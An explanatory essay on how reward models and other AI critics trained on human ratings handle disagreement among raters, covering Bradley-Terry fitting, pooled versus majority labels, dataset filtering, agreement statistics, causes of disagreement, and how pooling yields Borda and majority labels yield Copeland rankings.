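# How AI critics trained on human ratings treat disagreement among raters

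## How ratings from several people become one critic's score

In AI training, a critic is a model that learns from human ratings to score another model's outputs. Developers use critics because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a language model in training produces far more text than any workforce could read. They pay raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) to judge a sample of the text, train a critic on those judgements, and use the critic to score the rest. The model being scored is called the policy, and the whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

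Raters often disagree, but the critic usually returns a single score, and a developer cannot tell from it whether any rater objected.

After a language model's first pass over large amounts of text, developers now train it on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, as well as with RLHF. But no program can check whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so developers still use raters to judge that sort of quality. NVIDIA, where Wang and colleagues work, was still collecting new preference data for RLHF when it published *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two recent language models.

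### One prompt, two responses, five raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines prompts from public collections of ratings on which raters disagreed. One prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Response A explains that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, while Response B lists methods.

Suppose that five raters compare the two without misreading anything, and that three prefer A and two prefer B. The three who prefer A think a list of methods will get animals hurt. The other two think the owner asked a fair question, and that a firm hand on a collar is not cruelty. This is a contested case, meaning that competent, attentive raters give opposing judgements for reasons they would stand by.

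*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in RLHF. Raters rank the model's outputs, and their rankings are combined where several people ranked the same output. The developer then trains a reward model on the result and adjusts the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

Developers start by collecting ratings, and their methods vary. Some ask raters only which response is better. Wang and colleagues gave their raters a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with a separate option for "neither response is valid", and asked them to justify their rating in a sentence or two.

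At the second step, the developer can either use the majority label or pool the labels. Using the majority label turns the five votes into one record, in which A beats B. Pooling produces five separate records, three with A ahead and two with B ahead, without noting which rater gave which label. Either way, each record is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt with the preferred one marked.

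### From votes to a score

The critic at the third step is typically a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt.

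To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a total penalty over all the preference pairs:

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

In each pair, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other. A pair adds little to the total loss if y⁺ scores well above y⁻, and a lot if it scores below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

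The pet prompt shows what hangs on the choice between pooled and majority labels. With five pooled records, three pull the gap up and two pull it down, and the loss for this prompt is lowest where σ(gap) equals 3/5. That puts the gap at the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. With a majority label there is only one record and nothing pulls the other way. The penalty is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it goes on falling for as long as the gap grows. A unanimous vote of five to nothing would have produced exactly the same record. (A real reward model does not fit each prompt on its own. It uses the same parameters for tens of thousands of them, so the gap it ends up with depends on similar prompts too.)

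Even the pooled result is ambiguous. A 60% chance of preferring A could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A and might choose B on another day. It could also mean that three raters firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B. The formula gives both situations the same gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth. Using the formula does not require believing that human values really are single numbers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading it as a local approximation. Any trouble comes from what developers do with the number afterwards.

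What they do is train the policy to raise it. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the critic scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the policy's average score. The second penalizes the policy π for moving away from the model it started from, π_ref, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so the critic's score counts for more when β is smaller. If responses that decline to list methods score higher than responses that list them, the policy will drift towards declining, without any further input from the five raters.

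### Three kinds of critic, two uses

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative reward model first writes out a judgement in prose. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA report, describes a generative one. The critic compares two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, plus a ranking score to break ties. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, and the critic compares each response with two others. A response's average score across those two comparisons is its basic reward, before adjustments for length.

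A critic may reason at length about a response, but the policy receives only a number. NVIDIA's later critic, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), can judge a pair of responses separately on each of several principles, though only the overall scores serve as reward. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the company replaced the overall score with the mean of the scores on each rubric, which is still a single number.

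An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts, or sometimes trains, to grade or compare responses. *RightDiff* (2026) lists off-the-shelf judges as a separate family because they need no training for the task. They are less directly connected to raters, since human preferences usually shaped the underlying model earlier, for another purpose. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automated judgements about websites, an off-the-shelf judge gives a developer the abilities of a leading model immediately, while a reward model with enough training data from the right field can be more accurate and cheaper to run.

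Safety classifiers, the third kind, sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. They typically output a label with a confidence score.

Developers use critics as a source of reward in training, as described above, and as a check on outputs. In rejection sampling, a simpler variant of the first use, the policy writes several responses, and further training uses only those that the critic scores highly. When critics serve as a check, a classifier screens what a model writes or a judge grades a finished model against its competitors. A mistaken check can block an acceptable answer or pass a bad one. A mistaken reward has a wider effect because it changes what the policy tends to write.

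### Where the disagreement goes

A three-to-two split can drop out of this pipeline at five places, and one is enough.

Disagreement among raters may never be recorded, because an item may have only one rater. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors but, to save money, collected only one label per comparison in most cases. Where contractors did label the same items, they agreed about 73% of the time. If the pet prompt goes to one of its five raters at random, there is a two in five chance that the record will show B ahead of A, with no sign that most of the other raters would have preferred A. The OpenAI researchers wrote that multiple labels could help to find where their contractors disagreed.

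Filtering is subtler, because the developer does ask several people. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per item and dropped any item that even one rater had marked as having no valid response. Of the remaining ratings, they kept the three that agreed most. If those three were still more than two points apart, they dropped the item, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded. Say the five scores on the pet prompt are −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, with minus favouring A. The three closest are −2, −1 and −1, so the two ratings favouring B are dropped as outliers. The average rounds to −1, and the prompt goes into the data as a slight preference for A. The test for disagreement can never remove an item with five ratings if it measures the distance from highest to lowest score, because at least three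 raters must be on the same side, and raters on the same side are at most two points apart. Items that average out at zero, which include some of the most evenly divided, stay in the published data but are not used to train the reward model.

After this filtering, the remaining ratings agree very well. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which they attribute partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control. For HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, Zhang and colleagues put the excluded items and ratings back and got 0.39. The two collections put the question to raters differently, so filtering cannot explain the whole difference, but the 0.89 alone gives a misleading idea of how much people agree. NVIDIA later used the data from Wang and colleagues to train the critic in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which labels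 the recorded scores "ground truth" in its training formula. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF with a critic of the same type.

Another old and simple method is to use the majority label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the usual ways to handle a tie, which are to discard the item or ask one more rater. According to the same survey, the method assumes that all raters are equally reliable and make errors at random. On the pet prompt, that would mean two of the five raters made random errors. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers take the majority vote before they fit the reward model.

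A developer who keeps every vote may still discard the record of who cast it. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail in published ratings. The least detailed and most common is a single combined label. Some datasets give the share of raters who chose each label, some give each anonymous rater's own labels, and a few add background such as age, gender or race. Shares alone show that the pet prompt divided people 60 to 40, but not whether the same two people dissent on every question about animals or whether both work as dog trainers.

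Finally, a critic that returns one number per response cannot report the five votes separately, even if a developer trains it on all of them and on detailed information about each rater.

### The argument against the single score

Researchers who object to this way of doing things make an argument that, put in order, goes like this:

1. Much disagreement among raters is not error.
2. A single score resolves the disagreement by a rule that nobody openly chose. (The rule turns out to resemble known voting systems, the Borda count or, with majority labels, Copeland's method.)
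3. Some of the views lost in this way have a claim to count.
4. The critic does not mark the cases where this happened, so a contested case can look like a settled one.
5. Training against the critic turns the result into fixed behaviour.

Therefore critics should keep the disagreement.

Each premise is open to dispute. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data and concludes that treating disagreement as noise is a fallacy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions the more basic assumption that there is always a preference behind a rating, since people asked for an opinion will often make one up on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Where a correct label does exist, *The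 Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which no method recovers it better than a majority vote. That result doesn't settle questions like how to discipline a pet, but many rating tasks do have a correct label.

On the second premise, Coyne finds that technical reports often justify their choices only partly or not at all. But "nobody openly chose" is too strong as a general charge, since Wang and colleagues published their filtering rule and their reason for it. Coyne also shows why the third premise depends on what raters are for. If raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, a dissenter has merely guessed wrong about what the developer wants, and a yes-or-no majority label is often fine. If raters stand in for the public, dissenters have a better claim to have their views reflected in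 the label. Even then, majority rule is a familiar way to settle disagreement, and the losing side can often accept it, particularly if it wins on other questions.

The arithmetic above is a problem for the fourth premise. Pooled labels should produce a narrow gap on a three-to-two split and a wide one on a unanimous vote, so a narrow gap would be some sign of disagreement. But Zhang and colleagues found that the trained critics they tested mostly do not behave this way. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, hypothesizes that combined labels make models overconfident on contested inputs well beyond hate speech, but its evidence covers only one kind of model on one dataset.

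Halpern and colleagues note that hard optimisation can turn a small gap between two scores into a large shift in what the policy writes. The KL penalty is meant to limit that shift. By 2026, RLHF is also only one of many stages in a typical training recipe, so later stages may weaken or undo its effects.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion needs its own support. Halpern and colleagues point out that the policy may not represent the raters faithfully even if the critic does, because the policy is produced in a separate step. Raters also sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question before building a critic that preserves the disagreement.

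## Why raters disagree: error, ambiguity, taste and values

The first premise of the argument against the single score is that much disagreement among raters is not error. Whether that is true depends on what causes the disagreement, and most cases come from one of five sources.

Errors are either judgements the rater would take back after a second look or ratings made without judgement, such as random clicks. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about responses to a prompt asking for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who prefers that response has probably missed the mistake.

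Sometimes the task is underspecified, so raters are in effect answering different questions. Another prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response follows this instruction by introducing itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other by printing a command line and waiting for input.

Taste is a preference that needs no further reason. For example, two recipes for refried beans written in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" can both be competent, and a rater may simply find one funnier.

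Raters can also agree on the facts about two responses and weigh them differently. For example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters may agree that the long one is more thorough and the short one is quicker to read, but still prefer different responses.

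Finally, raters may hold conflicting values. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A response that took either side would conflict with the views of about half the respondents.

These causes can be hard to tell apart. Raters may prefer short answers purely as a matter of taste, or because they think long ones waste people's time. Raters of the pet prompt disagree about both what counts as cruelty and whether a list of methods would get animals hurt. But the distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer can correct an error or rewrite an ambiguous question, but no rewording will settle the argument over Bumiputera privileges.

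### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in one number. The simplest is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In *DesignPref* (2025), trained designers each compared 600 pairs of screen designs. On average, any two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time. They chose the two sides about equally often, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.248.

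Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the designers, that is 1 − 0.376 / 0.5, which is again 0.248. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can give a near miss less weight than a reversal.

Both statistics can mislead. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Their kappa is still 0, because someone who accepts everything would agree with the other rater that often whatever the materials contained. Kappa can also change with the number of options. When the designers had to record both which option they preferred and how strongly, their kappa fell from 0.248 to 0.114.

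A low kappa does not show which of the five sources of disagreement is responsible. Suppose the designers all share one standard of good design, but each misapplies it to a random quarter of the pairs. Two designers will then agree when both are right (0.75 × 0.75) or both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25), which is 62.5% of the time. Now suppose instead that no designer makes mistakes, but any two have opposite tastes on three pairs in eight. They will also agree on 62.5% of pairs. Kappa is 0.25 in both cases, but a majority vote would correct errors in the first and discard some designers' tastes in the second.

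### The case for noise

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that gives a strong argument for taking a majority vote. It assumes that a question has a correct answer and that each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of finding it. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of three raters is right 78% of the time. This rises to 84% with five raters, 92% with eleven and 98% with twenty-five.

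Five raters like these would split three to two on 44% of items and be unanimous on only 17%, even though every item had a correct answer and nobody held an unusual opinion. Many split votes therefore don't prove that raters differ deeply.

The theorem also implies that adding raters can make the majority less accurate. If a question is misleading enough that each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five raters is right 32% of the time and the majority of eleven only 25%.

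Condorcet's theorem gives every rater an equal vote, but in 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to weight raters by their reliability without knowing the correct answers in advance. In their model, each item has one true label, and each rater has a set of error rates, meaning the chance of giving each possible label when a particular label is true. The procedure starts by guessing the true labels, for example from the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates from how often they depart from these guesses, and uses those rates to recalculate how probable each label is. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

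Suppose three raters choose A and two choose B, and the procedure estimates that each of the three is right 60% of the time and each of the two 90% of the time. The votes for A multiply the odds in its favour by (0.6 / 0.4)³, or about 3.4. The votes for B multiply the odds in its favour by (0.9 / 0.1)², or 81. If A and B started out equally likely, B is now 24 times as likely to be correct, so the procedure favours B over the majority's choice. As Paun, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), models of this type had by then proven better than majority voting at finding correct labels. But Dawid and Skene's model explains dissent only as error. If a rater consistently applies a minority view, the procedure assigns that rater a high error rate and gives their votes less weight.

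Some raters are unreliable. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors who improve OpenAI's models. One described colleagues losing their jobs "all the time" for using AI to do the work. Another, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. A handful of anonymous interviews can't show how common this is. AI use might not show up as disagreement, since raters who copy answers from the same model will tend to agree.

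Some researchers have also long thought that much of the disagreement in older preference data is random. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a body of research that treats wrong labels as a fault to remove or work around. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in each of two well-known collections, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses) and TL;DR (comparisons of summaries). It then reversed every label that differed from the reward model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Policies trained on the altered labels beat policies trained on the originals by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR.

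That result fits the noise view but does not establish it. A reward model trained on everybody's labels learns what most raters favour, so the labels that conflict with its predictions will include sincere minority judgements as well as mistakes, and the researchers reversed both. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examines part of the Anthropic collection more closely and attributes most of the unreliable labels there to harmful suggestions in both responses (39%), misinformation in both (36%) and different criteria among the raters (25%). Raters may well pick at random when both responses are harmful, but a rater who cares more about harmlessness than helpfulness has not made a mistake.

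Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that ratings always reflect real preferences, but they accept that disagreement is mostly random error in many tasks, namely those where raters understand the question in the same way, have settled opinions and use a form that does not distort them. In those tasks, combining the ratings recovers the truth. It is still an open question how much of the disagreement in preference data arises under those conditions.

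### What the split pairs are about

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets for which they had every rater's individual judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each with four raters who said which response was better and by how much. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters who scored the two responses separately from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater recorded a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

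Those rates alone don't refute the noise view. If four raters held identical opinions and each erred independently 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter (ignoring ties). To study why the raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each collection to see whether they could apply the list consistently.

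| Cause | What raters differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume in the user | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to decline because of possible harm | 16% | 0% |
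| Capabilities | Whether to attempt the task or plead inability | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer a provocative request | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response contains a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a typical pair has more than one cause of disagreement. For example, a long response with headings may compete against a short plain one that also contains an error, and nobody can tell from the votes which difference decided them. Errors contribute to disagreement in 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual leanings rather than mistakes.

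The evidence for that conclusion has three weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, without asking the raters. They also classified only pairs on which raters diverged. Responses often differ in length even when all raters agree on the winner, so a difference in length does not prove that length caused the disagreement. Finally, the three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

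Random mistakes don't explain why so many disagreements occur on pairs that obviously differ in style or interpretation. If the table is even roughly right, the first premise holds, but mainly because people differ about length and layout, and less because of moral conflict. Neither safety nor the choice between two refusals appears as a cause of disagreement in HelpSteer2, while MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which were bound to provoke such disputes. A reader who likes bullet points loses something when a critic scores paragraphs higher, but a person loses something different when a critic's scores go against their moral objection.

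### Agreement on the parts

If raters often weigh the same facts differently, they should agree more about a response's individual qualities than about which response wins. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile*. They distinguished perception (how a judge compares two responses on a quality such as clarity or level of detail) from prioritization (how much each quality counts towards the final choice).

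In a study mostly about LLM judges, seven people also judged 21 pairs on which the LLM judges had disagreed. They agreed about the overall winner 57.6% of the time, not much better than chance, but about individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Carelessness is a poor explanation for that gap, because careless raters would have disagreed about the attributes too.

However, the sample is tiny. The human study covers 23 hand-picked pairs and 55 attribute comparisons, including two uncontroversial control pairs. Low agreement on the winner is to be expected when pairs are chosen for being divisive. High agreement on attributes may partly mean that the attributes were easy to judge, such as which of two workout plans is more specific.

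The much larger study of LLM judges shows the same pattern and its limits. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. On one request for a home workout, 19 judges split eleven to eight over the better response, although all 19 found the same response more specific and all 18 with a consistent view found the other response more insightful. But judges who chose different winners agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, so an average over many attributes can hide disputes about facts. The judges are also models, not people, and their agreement on attributes could come from similar training.

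### Forced choices

A rating form that allows only one winner can produce apparent disagreement where there is none. Chua and colleagues use the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If two raters would accept either date but must each choose one, they may choose differently and be recorded as disagreeing.

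To avoid this, Chua and colleagues let raters accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses and three raters, who marked every response as acceptable or not and explained why. On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. On those prompts, keeping only the most popular response would have discarded another that most of the raters accepted.

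The 79% reflects how readily participants approved of responses in general, and is weak evidence that they agreed about particular ones. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. With 20 participants and three raters per prompt, the result also can't be generalized to Malaysian opinion, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge.

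What remains is a simpler finding that matters more here. In 70% of cases, a participant looking at three responses accepted more than one. People will also use a tie option if they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, and they chose "about the same" for 148 of 821 pairs. A forced choice would have turned each of those into a vote for one side. (Accepting both responses is compatible with preferring one of them, so a forced choice may also record a real but mild preference. The preference pair it produces does not distinguish a mild preference from a strong one.)

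### Opinions and rules

Whether a dissenting rater has made an error also depends on what the developer asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records what raters believe, from prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply a rule somebody else wrote.

In the pet prompt example, if the developer asked "Which response do you think is better?", the two raters who preferred the list of methods correctly reported their own opinions, and the split is the information the developer wanted. If the guidelines had told raters to mark down any response that recommends hitting an animal, and the list recommends it, the same two votes would be errors. Under prescriptive labelling, a split means either that some raters misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the developer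 should find out which.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
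|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. It is low for the personal-opinion group, despite 74% agreement, because the raters used one label much more than the other, which makes chance agreement high.)

This is some of the best evidence that disagreement can be more than carelessness. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much more diligent than the others, yet the group with guidelines disagreed on about 6% of comparisons and the group without them on 26%. If careless mistakes were common enough to explain the 26%, they should have appeared in the group with guidelines too. This doesn't rule out carelessness, since clear instructions may also make people pay more attention. The control group suggests that a short definition is not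 enough to make raters agree, and that people given one rely on their own views.

However, the raters in the second group agreed because they applied the guideline writers' view of hate speech, not because they had come to share one. A developer who leaves some people out of writing the guidelines may lose their opinions at that stage. Röttger and colleagues see advantages in such guidelines for a company that must enforce one content policy, because outsiders can read the rules and object to them. Descriptive labelling would need dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to survey opinion faithfully, and few datasets have more than a handful.

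Many developers have chosen neither method. According to Röttger and colleagues, most datasets did not address the raters' subjectivity, so they neither record a clear range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently. Developers who ask which response is more "helpful", without saying to whom or in what way, invite raters to give their own opinions. If they then treat the minority answer as noise, they assume a rule that the raters never saw.

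### Telling error from difference

Adding more raters can't show whether everyone leans slightly toward response A or whether raters are split into two groups with firm, opposing preferences, because A could get 60% of the votes in either case. More raters do make the average rating more stable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for text and speech, found that ratings needed three or four raters per item to be moderately reliable.

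Asking the same five people again distinguishes a shared leaning from a firm split. If everyone only leans towards A, each person will choose A about 60% of the time. If there are two firm camps, the same three people will choose A each time and the same two will choose B.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each person had a fixed preference but departed from it at random one time in five, two attempts would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, which is 68%. Under this model, two different people with identical preferences would match no more often than that. Ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely,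 but the result is evidence against treating every dissenting vote as a settled conviction.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as rewording the question or changing the order of the items. They trace the concern to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. But consistency is limited evidence, because raters will also pass every retest if they hold the same false belief each time, or if they always read the question in the same way but differently from everyone else.

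Asking raters for reasons can catch some of these cases. A rater who explains that the Sieve of Eratosthenes solves the problem has revealed an error, and one who explains that the user sounded upset has revealed a reading of the task. With prescriptive labelling, the developer can ask raters to name the guideline they applied to each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that raters seldom keep track of this, so there is usually no record of which guideline decided a label. Reasons are not conclusive, because people can invent them afterwards. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded raters' stated reasons and how they read the responses. Raters who gave the same reason were somewhat more likely to agree, but the link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The reading patterns were clearer. Raters who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses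 more often, which suggests that at least some disagreements come from indecision.

A third test is whether anything predicts where raters disagree, since purely random slips should not follow a pattern. Part of the pattern favours the noise view, because disagreement is more common on close calls, where slips and faint preferences would be expected to produce it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines HelpSteer3, the collection by Wang and colleagues, and finds evidence that strong judgements from some raters predict agreement from another rater whose judgement the researchers had withheld. The designers in *DesignPref* also agreed more on the types of screen that drew strong preferences.

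Pairs on which raters have strong, opposing preferences do not fit that explanation, so they are the best candidates for contested cases. Zhang and colleagues found that these pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Some splits also follow the raters' backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which raters who were not Black were more likely to label African American English as toxic, a pattern that independent mistakes would not produce.

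Predictable disagreement is not always meaningful, however. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, participants who heard the responses one after the other strongly favoured the more recent one. If raters heard them in different orders, an analyst could predict much of their disagreement from the order alone, and none of that disagreement would reflect a difference of opinion. Playing each pair to the same rater in both orders would reveal this effect.

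## The voting rule hidden in a single score

The second premise of the argument against the single score is that the score resolves disagreement by a rule nobody openly chose. The pet prompt has only two responses, which is too few to reveal the rule. Pooled labels and majority labels both put A ahead, though by different margins. With three or more responses, the two methods can pick different winners.

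Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours, which can stand for three responses to one prompt. Two raters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If every rater compares every pair, red beats green by five votes to none, and blue beats both red and green by three to two. Yet a reward model trained on all fifteen pooled labels gives red the highest score, even though blue is the first choice of most raters.

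### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Red comes first because the fit ranks responses by their total number of wins. Red has seven (five against green and two against blue), blue has six and green has two. Ranking candidates by this total is called the Borda count. In an election, each voter would give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, which would produce the same totals. Each colour takes part in ten votes, so red beats a randomly chosen alternative 70% of the time, compared with 60% for blue and 20% for green.

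Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled labels ranks responses in Borda order if raters compare all pairs equally often, labels are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central step to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

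The proof is short. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response z. If y's score goes up slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

Σ_z [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

where the sum runs over all the responses to the prompt. (A response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, so that term is zero.) Each term is y's chance of beating z according to the fitted scores, minus the share of raters who actually preferred y. At the lowest possible loss, no small change to any score can help, so the sum is zero for every response. That means

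Σ_z P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is the total that the fitted scores predict for y. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is increasing. So a response with a higher Borda score than another also has a higher fitted score.

For the three colours, the loss is lowest when green scores 0, blue 1.24 and red 1.55.

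| Comparison | Raters who agree | Chance according to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The scores give the wrong chances for all three pairs, and they reverse the vote between red and blue. But each color's chances still average to its actual share of wins. For red, the chances are 82% and 58%, which average to the 70% of votes it won.

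Developers often add a small penalty on large scores so that the fit has a definite solution. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that each response's actual average win rate then equals its predicted average win rate plus a fixed multiple of its score. Both terms rise with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda order.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

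A developer who takes majority labels first turns the fifteen votes into three records: red over green, blue over red and blue over green. The same proof applies, except that every share of raters is now 1 or 0. A response's total is therefore the number of other responses it beats in a majority vote. Ranking by that number is Copeland's rule, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue now gets the highest score. (As with the pet prompt's majority label, the gaps have no natural limit, so this assumes a penalty on large scores.)

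The same raters with the same opinions can therefore produce a critic that favours either red or blue, depending on a step that many technical reports would describe only briefly.

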